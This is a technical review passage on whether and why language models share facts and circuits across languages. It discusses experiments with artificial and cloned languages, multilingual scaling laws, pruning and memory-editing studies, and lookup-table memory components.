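Perplexity reflects everything a model has learned about a language, so it is a weak measure of whether the model shares facts between languages. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied facts specifically in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*. They invented people with cities and years of birth and death, and stated these facts in two artificial languages made of sentence templates. Names, cities and years were the same in both languages, but the other words were different. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models, most with about 2 million parameters, recalled nearly every fact in its original language, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

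The difference was already visible early in training. Models that later failed to transfer facts between languages went through a phase when they represented two different facts in the same language more similarly than the same fact in two languages. A score based on this comparison correlated with accuracy across languages at 0.97.

Blum and colleagues identify two properties of the training text that lead to separate representations. A language is informative if knowing it helps predict the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than Berlin. It is extractable if it is easy to recognise. When a language has both properties, the model learns to use the language as a clue before it learns individual facts, and then stores the facts separately for each language.

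They tested each property by changing it. Transfer improved when they added new facts so that every city and year appeared equally often in both languages, and worsened when they added the same facts in a way that increased the imbalance. To change how easy the languages were to recognise, they trained models that read one character at a time. Transfer was better when both languages were in lower case than when one was in capitals.

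Using a tenth or ten times the usual number of parameters did not substantially affect transfer between languages, and neither did varying the weight decay from 0 to 0.4. Having ten times as many facts did not improve transfer either. These changes should matter most if a shortage of parameters causes sharing.

However, these models were probably never short of space. One dataset contained 2,000 births and deaths, each with a city and a year, or about 22,500 bits in total. A model with 200,000 parameters could hold many times that. The experiments therefore show that models with ample room can share facts completely across languages, but not what a real shortage would do.

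This account may also help explain why clones stay separate. In Howe and Wingate's models, every token identifies the clone the text is in, and with eight clones, this rules out seven-eighths of the vocabulary as the next token. Training therefore strongly favours learning to tell the clones apart early. In Blum and colleagues' languages, the answers used the same tokens in every language, so the model could predict them without identifying the language. Nobody has tested whether this difference accounts for the clone results.

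### Two copies of the same facts

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, combined clones with invented facts in much larger models. They inserted 2,048 facts into the training text, with each fact appearing a set number of times in each language. Their score is

100 × accuracy gained per appearance in the other language ÷ accuracy gained per appearance in the same language.

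A score of 100% means reading a fact in the other language is just as useful, and a score near zero means it is no use. Measurement noise can push the score slightly below zero.

| Two clones of English | Score |
|---|---|
| 360 million parameters | −2.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| 360 million parameters, same ordinary text in both clones | −0.1% |
| One-fifth of each matching pair of embeddings kept identical | 8.6% |
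| Half of each matching pair kept identical | 82.7% |
| Embeddings identical at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |

Different tokens alone were therefore enough to prevent facts from transferring, even when both clones had the same ordinary text. Starting with identical embeddings restored much of the transfer but not all of it, because training moved the embeddings apart. In Howe and Wingate's experiments, the same method had removed the whole increase in prediction loss, so transferring facts may require a closer match than general language modelling does.

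Gaber and colleagues then trained a model on English and Arabic, and facts hardly transferred, with a score of 0.9%. An objective that aligned internal activity raised the score only to 2.5%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English token of the same meaning, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised it to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary so that the languages still shared tokens but the meanings did not match, the score was 3.0%. Both dictionaries used the same set of tokens, so the improvement came mainly from showing the model which words had the same meaning, not from having fewer tokens to store.

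*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports that the limited transfer from English to Persian involved mostly general facts. Facts about Persian culture or places transferred at much lower rates. We would expect this if models are more likely to store facts separately for each language when a text's language predicts its topic. Another possible explanation is that English text mentions those facts less often.

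### Two formats competing for space

A model may also have to learn the same facts in two formats within one language. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and wrote each person's facts both as biographies and as questions with answers. They trained models with 35 million parameters and tested whether they could complete the biographies:

| Training text | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
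| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, with separate tokens | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with the same tokens | 18.8% |

When the training text included questions, the model recalled nearly 100% of their answers. But adding the questions made recall of the biographies much worse, and using the same tokens for both formats made it worse still. A model that stored each fact once and could reach it from either format should have done well on both. Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats were competing for capacity and that separate tokens partly protected the biographies from interference.

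A simple lack of storage is unlikely. If each person's facts took about as many bits as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, all 15,000 people would need about 714,000 bits. A model with 35 million parameters could hold almost 50 times that, even at one bit per parameter. Howe and Wingate chose the number of people to make memorising difficult, but the difficulty may have come from how training changed the weights rather than from the number of bits. If so, the experiment shows interference between formats but doesn't test the effect of a storage shortage.

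### What happens as developers add real languages

In multilingual models of a fixed size, performance in each language often falls as developers add more languages, a problem called the curse of multilinguality. This shows that languages compete for something, but the competition may not lead them to share.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect using 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For a model with K languages, N parameters and D tokens in the language they were testing, they fitted the loss with

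L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β.

L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training text become. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited text. If a model divided its parameters equally among K languages and shared nothing, each language would have N/K parameters, and φ would equal α. If adding languages used no extra capacity, φ would be zero.

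The fitted value of φ was 0.11. By the same formula, a model with four times as many languages needs only about 1.4 times as many parameters to keep the same loss in each, which implies that φ is about a quarter of α. The languages therefore use much less capacity together than they would separately. The fitted value of ψ was −0.04, which means that each language also needs somewhat less text of its own when the model covers more languages.

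These results are good evidence that sharing saves parameters, but they do not show that the need to save parameters caused the sharing. Languages with the same script helped each other more, or interfered less, than languages with different scripts, which fits the explanation based on shared tokens. We also cannot tell from the loss whether the languages share facts.

Other studies find the same decline when they control the amount of text. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) trained models to convert informal spelling into standard spelling. With 12 languages, performance fell about 40% from its peak when each new language added text, and about 52% when the total text stayed fixed. The results cannot show whether the decline came from too few parameters, less training in each language or interference between languages.

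*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images of text and so have no separate tokens for each language. Performance declined as languages were added, even though the amount of text and computation per language stayed fixed. Adding languages in a familiar script hurt performance about as much as adding new scripts, and a larger model more than made up for the losses. A shortage of capacity plausibly explains the decline, but the result was worse performance in the languages the models already had.

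Howe and Wingate also compared real languages with their clones. They trained models with 87 million to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, using either an ordinary shared vocabulary or separate tokens for each language. The two versions predicted English almost equally well, and both did worse than a model trained only on English. If separate tokens prevent sharing, the ordinary models must have shared little too. But English and Chinese have few tokens in common, so separating them changes less than it would for English and French. The models also trained for only 5,000 steps, too few for the larger ones, and Howe and Wingate do not extend the conclusion to large models.

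### Why do the two main studies disagree?

Dufter and Schütze found that the smaller model shared more, while Howe and Wingate found that models under severe pressure kept duplicate copies. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Dufter and Schütze | Howe and Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | Fill in hidden words | Predict the next token |
| Text | 17,000 sentences, the same in both clones, repeated 100 times | About 131 billion tokens of web text |
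| Measure of sharing | Similar internal activity | Prediction loss |
| Available space | Limited in the small model, ample in the large one | Limited in all models |

The studies may disagree partly because they measure sharing differently. Similar activity does not guarantee that a model can use what it learns in one language to make predictions in another. In Schäfer and colleagues' balanced model, the similarity between the clones' activity reached 0.88 in one early layer, although neither clone benefited from the other. That figure may exaggerate the match because it has no baseline from unrelated passages. Conversely, in Howe and Wingate's models with six clones and 75% paired text, strong weight decay greatly reduced the loss without clearly changing how similar the clones' activity was. Dufter and Schütze did not test whether text in one clone improved predictions in the other.

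Similar structure is even weaker evidence of sharing. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained separately on different languages, which could not have shared any circuits. After a single rotation, activity from one model transferred facts into another 66–85% of the time, compared with 76–98% when the activity came from the same model. Gaber and colleagues likewise found that their two clones' embeddings had similar overall structure, although matching tokens were not aligned. Dufter and Schütze's test is stricter because it compares activity without rotating it first.

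BERT's training also provides extra clues, because it uses the same special markers in both clones and sometimes replaces a hidden word with a random word from either one. But when Dufter and Schütze removed both clues from the small model, its score fell only from .70 to .68. Separate positions had a larger effect, but Howe and Wingate's models marked positions the same way for all their clones, so positions cannot explain why those models failed to share. The training task itself might still matter, but nobody has trained both kinds of model on the same clones to find out.

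Repeating the same sentences in both clones may also cause sharing. Dufter and Schütze's test with different halves of the New Testament suggests that matching text matters. Sharing also rose late, after many repetitions. Matching text was not enough to produce sharing in Gaber and colleagues' models, but they did not train on a small corpus a hundred times. No one has yet tested matching text together with heavy repetition in models that predict the next token.

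The severity of the shortage could also matter. Dufter and Schütze compared a model near its capacity with one well below it, whereas Howe and Wingate's models all had far more text than they could store. A mild shortage might lead a model to merge two copies it has already learned well. Under a severe shortage, the model may fill its parameters with two incomplete copies and never develop a shared one, as Johnston and colleagues suggest happens with two-hop answers. This would reconcile the studies, but it is speculation. Testing it would require training models of several sizes on the same clones, with amounts of text from well below their capacity to well above it, and measuring both internal similarity and prediction loss.

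## Why do larger models share more, if shortage is the cause?

In Anthropic's comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. If a shortage of parameters makes models share circuits, the larger model should have shared less.

### How solid is the size effect?

The comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size, and people who used its measure of overlap later found a problem with it. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee reported that the overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. This may be because a model needs some context to work out what a passage is about, but longer passages also give features more chances to become active by accident or for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as position in the text. The amount of accidental activity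 could differ between the two models.

Other studies also find more transfer between languages in larger models, though the effect is smaller. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) tested whether knowledge about films, sports and music carries over from one language to another. Larger models did better in every model family, but the gains shrank as the models grew, and scores for music were high at every size.

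Better transfer scores don't necessarily mean more sharing. *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (2021) describes larger versions of XLM-R, a multilingual model that learns by filling in hidden words. The developers trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in other languages. The first of the larger versions scored 1.4 percentage points higher on average than XLM-R. When the models trained on the task in every language, the improvement was 1.8 points. The larger model was better at the task, and its advantage was no greater when it had to transfer the skill from English.

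### Are larger models just as short of space?

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so these models could be just as short of parameters, relative to their training data, as smaller ones. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) raises the possibility that models might eventually become large enough to stop aligning their languages, but argues that the supply of text grows much faster than the models do.

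The shortage claim depends on the ratio of material to capacity, M/C. If text and parameters grow in proportion, the ratio stays constant and so should the amount of sharing. On this account, sharing increases only if the text grows faster than the parameters, and in some published families it grows more slowly. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for LLaMA, Meta's family of open models. The 13-billion-parameter version trained on 77 tokens per parameter and the 33-billion version on 42. At one bit per token and 3.6 bits of capacity per parameter, the text amounts to about 21 times the smaller model's capacity and 12 times the larger one's, so both models are short of space, but the larger one is less so.

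This explanation can therefore account for why large models still share, but it can account for why they share more only if their training text grew faster than their parameter count. Neither figure is public for the two Claude models.

*How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* also argues that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would not find a solution that handles every language well while keeping the languages separate, because training mixes sentences from all of them. The later experiments on cloned languages count against this, since those models kept the clones largely separate even though training mixed them together.

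*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training, and found them consistent across sizes. By the same rough count, the training text held about 1,200 times as much information as the smallest model could store and 30 times as much as the largest could. The severity of the shortage evidently made little difference to these circuits, though they were for particular tasks and not for sharing between languages.

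### More layers for meaning

Extra parameters often come as extra layers, and a model needs some of its layers just to recognise its input. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a 2026 paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, gives the example of a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, the first two layers represent only the country Wales. The fourth represents a royal title, and the sixth represents Diana.

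Suppose that models of any depth use their first six layers to recognise words and names, and their last six to choose words in the output language. A 16-layer model then has four layers left for meaning, a quarter of the total, while a 48-layer model has 36, or three-quarters. If languages share features mainly in those middle layers, the deeper model will share a larger proportion of its features even if the two models differ only in depth.

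Smaller models already have such a middle stage. *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022) compared several sizes of XLM-R and of XGLM, which predicts the next token. In all of them, the representations of different languages first became more alike and then separated towards the output. Depth could therefore affect how much a model shares without being the reason it shares at all. A test of this would compare deep, narrow models with shallow, wide ones that have the same number of parameters. The comparison of the two Claude models doesn't do this.

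### Does training prefer simple solutions anyway?

Training may favour simple solutions even when a model has more parameters than it needs. The usual evidence is a form of double descent seen when researchers enlarge the model but keep the data fixed. Performance on new examples often gets worse as the model approaches the size at which it can only just fit its training data, then improves again beyond that size. A model of that size has essentially one way to fit the data, and the resulting fit usually behaves erratically between the training examples. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. A shortage of parameters cannot explain this later improvement, because it happens as the model gains spare parameters.

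A small calculation shows how a preference for small weights could also lead to sharing. Take an English word and a French word that should both activate the same output with a strength of 1. Each word first activates an intermediate feature, which then activates the output, and the strength of this path is the product of its two weights. If the words use separate features, the best choice is four weights of 1, whose squares add up to 4. If they share a feature with an outgoing weight of v, each incoming weight has to be 1/v, and the sum of squares is

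2/v² + v².

The minimum of this sum is 2√2, or about 2.83. With n languages, the total is 2n for separate features and 2√n for a shared one. For eight languages, that is 16 and about 5.7. The shared feature has the lower total however many unused features the model has.

However, real training does not always reach the solution with the smaller weights, as Howe and Wingate's clones showed. The advantage in this calculation is also the same at every model size, so it doesn't explain why larger models would share more.

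*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the preference for simple solutions becomes stronger as models grow. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis separately from the other effects of size. The hypothesis also has to fit with results in which size did harm, such as Wang, Tan and colleagues' finding that the largest models overfitted after long training on networks of facts.

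### Do models converge because they describe the same world?

Huh and colleagues' main hypothesis is that models become alike because their training data all come from the same world. A photograph of a red ball and a sentence about it are different records of the same ball. A model that represents the world well enough to predict one kind of record will therefore resemble a model that predicts the other. Larger models should be better at finding this common representation, so they should be more alike.

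To measure this, Huh and colleagues took each item in a dataset, found its nearest neighbours in each of two models, and calculated the fraction that matched. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed better on other tasks were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia captions and the matching pictures. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with the vision models'. More detailed captions increased the agreement further. However, the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

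The trend may also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects that some of the apparent convergence may be chance correlation, which has more room to occur as models grow.

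Experiments that train a separate model for each language give the hypothesis some support. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that models of nine languages became steadily more similar as the training text for each grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models shared no parameters, so this similarity must have come from the structure of the text and the way training works. But two models of the same language, trained on different amounts of text, were more alike than models of different languages.

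Two models can be alike without sharing anything, and so can two copies inside one model. The cloned languages described exactly the same world, so a common world may make sharing possible, but something else has to connect the copies.

### An orderly arrangement that saves no space

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, tested the link between economy and structure more directly. They gave models arbitrary connections to memorise, arranged like a railway map with many separate lines running from one central station. Each training example paired a station with one of its neighbours. Knowing some of the connections did not help predict the others, so the data contained no rule that would shorten the list.

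A model can memorise such a map either by storing a lookup table of neighbours or by placing the stations in its internal space so that stations on the same line are close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the second method geometric memory. It records which stations belong to the same line, information that no single example provides.

The difference matters for a harder question, in which the model is given the last station on a line and has to name the first station after the centre. With a lookup table, the model has to trace the line back one station at a time, for up to ten steps. With the geometric arrangement, it only has to choose the neighbour of the central station that is closest to the last station. The researchers trained transformers on all the connections and on the answers for 75% of the lines. On maps of up to 50,000 stations, the models answered for the remaining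 lines with up to 100% accuracy.

The models might have arranged the stations this way because the question required it. But the arrangement also appeared when the researchers trained them only on pairs of neighbours. They then checked whether economy or ease of learning could be responsible:

- **Capacity:** the models had enough room for a lookup table. Their layers had about 400 dimensions, enough by one theoretical estimate to store about 160,000 connections, while the largest maps had about 100,000 counting both directions. On small maps, models with frozen embeddings did learn the table.
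- **Penalties on weights:** wide models still formed the geometric arrangement with weight decay and dropout switched off.
- **Speed:** on small maps, a lookup table formed after two training steps, and the geometric arrangement took about 100.
- **Compactness:** for maps like these, the lookup table needs either the same number of bits as the geometric arrangement or at most twice as many. The same is true of the sizes of the weights.

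These results count against saving space as the general cause of organised representations. If it were the only cause, we would not expect a model to replace a lookup table that fits, is quicker to find and can be just as compact. In the versions where the table is up to twice as large, saving space could still contribute a little.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not have a full explanation. In a much simpler network with only an embedding layer, they found that training keeps the broadest patterns in a map and gradually filters out the finer ones, even when space is not limited. Transformers seem to do something similar but combine it with ordinary lookup. The researchers also acknowledge that a subtler form of economy might play a role, and that facts in natural language are far less tidy than these maps. On the largest maps, the models succeeded only when given every connection in both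 directions, so this kind of memory is still subject to the reversal curse.

### What does shrinking a model destroy?

Experimenters can also change a language model's capacity after training. Jin and colleagues removed weights from four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, using a method that adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. They measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

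| Task | Weights they could remove |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts from training | 30–40% |
| Answering from a passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Working out a rule from examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

For the last task, each prompt contained 32 lists of four numbers with their categories, and the model had to categorise a new list. The rules were random, so facts from training didn't help. The result also held when Jin and colleagues made the lists so long that the original models could barely learn the rule, so easy tasks alone don't explain it.

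They suggest the difference arises because the space needed for facts grows with the number of facts, whereas a small set of weights can learn many kinds of pattern from a prompt. This fits the claim that general circuits need few parameters. Removing weights occasionally helped. One smaller version of OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, was 9.7% more accurate at following passages that contradicted known facts, perhaps because it recalled those facts less readily.

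Pruning can show which abilities depend on few weights, but not whether a shortage of parameters during training would have created them. To examine this, Jin and colleagues compared OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced recall by more than 5%. On questions with a passage in the prompt, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest one. The smaller models kept most of their general abilities, but the shortage of parameters did not make them better than the larger models at using the prompt.

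### Removing the weights that memorise

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed weights according to how widely the model uses them. They judged this by how sharply the model's predictions get worse when its weights change in a particular direction. Predictions on a memorised passage are very sensitive to changes in a few directions, but these directions differ between passages, so they nearly disappear in an average over a lot of text. Directions that matter for many inputs remain prominent.

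The researchers ranked the directions in this way, using about 20 million tokens, and removed the least widely used ones from three feed-forward layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it recited 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
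|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Memorised text and general abilities therefore use partly separate weights, even in a model trained on far more text than it could store. They still share some weights, since the edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

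Within factual recall, the damage was worst for relations that are rare in training text. Accuracy fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changed for naming a country's largest city. The researchers ordered the relations by how readily a related model handles each with a single linear formula, like those Hernandez and colleagues fitted. The least damaged relations are therefore those most likely to have a general access mechanism.

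Arithmetic is the surprising case, because its rules are general. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised sums, or it may have a precise circuit that little else uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku's stored table for adding final digits would fit either description. A circuit can evidently compute something general and still depend on weights that few inputs use.

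### Adding a separate memory

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse and gave models a component designed for lookup. This component, Engram, converts the last two or three tokens to an address with a fixed formula and fetches a list of numbers from a very large table. A gate then reduces the list's influence if the list doesn't suit the context. The gate opened most for fixed phrases and names such as "Alexander the Great".

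If a shortage of parameters causes models to learn general circuits, an easy way to memorise should make those circuits less necessary. Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward blocks in each layer but uses only a few for each token. They cut the number of these blocks from 72 to 55 per layer and gave the 5.7 billion parameters this freed to Engram's table. The models with and without the table each had 26.7 billion parameters, did the same amount of computation per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion parameters and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

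| Test | No table | Table, same total size | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts about less famous subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Reasoning improved more than recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the model being able to look up names and phrases in the table, as in the example of Diana, instead of using its early layers to assemble them, which leaves more layers for other work. Layer 5 of the model with the table was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it, which supports the idea that depth is scarce.

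With the table switched off after training, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never trained without the table, so some of this drop may come from the sudden change rather than the loss of stored facts.

The two models of equal size had the same number of parameters but could use them differently. The model with the larger table had more parameters, and it did better on most tests but slightly worse on a few, possibly because it needed longer training. In smaller models, the best results came from giving the table about 20–25% of the spare parameters, and performance declined when it got more or less than that. These benchmark scores don't show whether the models formed more general circuits, but easier memorising clearly did not make them worse at reasoning.

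### Growing before shrinking

Andrej Karpathy has argued that models need to be so large because they memorise so much. In a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced, he calls current training wasteful because it makes models memorise the internet. He says that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text, so a model cannot learn one without a great deal of the other. He concludes that models have to get larger before they can get smaller. Large models would help rewrite the training text into better forms, and much smaller models could then learn to think from it, though they would know less chemistry.

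In an interview with Patel in October 2025, Karpathy said models should lose much of their knowledge but keep a "cognitive core" of methods for solving problems, as Global Advisors' *Quote* records. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi doubts that the methods and the knowledge can be separated so cleanly, since someone equally clever who knew far less would in practice make much worse judgements.

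The experiments on trained models give each of them some support. Reading and logical reasoning survived edits that destroyed memorised text, so a model does not need all its knowledge for either. But the same edits damaged arithmetic, which a cognitive core would presumably need. Karpathy's claim is also about the training text, not the weights, and the experiments don't test whether a small model would learn to reason better from rewritten text.

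Karpathy thinks small models trained on ordinary web text are at a disadvantage because facts take up the space they need for thinking. Bricken has a similar worry, and Johnston and colleagues found that their small models did fill up with memorised two-hop answers. If the same happens with languages, larger models share more because they have room left after memorising.

### Changing parameters and text separately

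The explanations make different predictions once an experimenter stops increasing parameters and text together.

| Explanation | More parameters, same text | More text, same parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of parameters | Less sharing | More sharing |
| More layers for meaning | More, if the parameters go into extra layers | Little change |
| Preference for simplicity that grows with size | More sharing | No clear prediction |
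| Models of the same world | More, until the model is large enough | More sharing |
| Facts take up the space | More sharing | Less, if the text adds mainly facts |

Adding parameters while keeping the text fixed is a more useful test than adding text. If a shortage of parameters causes sharing, then sharing should fall as parameters are added. The other explanation, that models become alike because they are learning about the same world, doesn't predict a fall. Adding text can't distinguish between the two explanations.

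Longpre and colleagues examined model size and training length separately for real languages. They measured how much training on one language improved predictions in another, and found that larger models benefited more. Among pairs of languages that helped each other, the benefit rose modestly with size. The shortage claim predicts the opposite. This is better evidence than the comparison of two Claude models, although it measures prediction rather than shared circuits. Dufter and Schütze's conflicting result comes from a tiny corpus.

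Howe and Wingate's much larger experiments with clones show no clear effect of model size. Larger models may share more between real languages partly because they are better at using clues that clones lack, such as shared spellings. The size effect would then come from how well models learn, not how much they can store.
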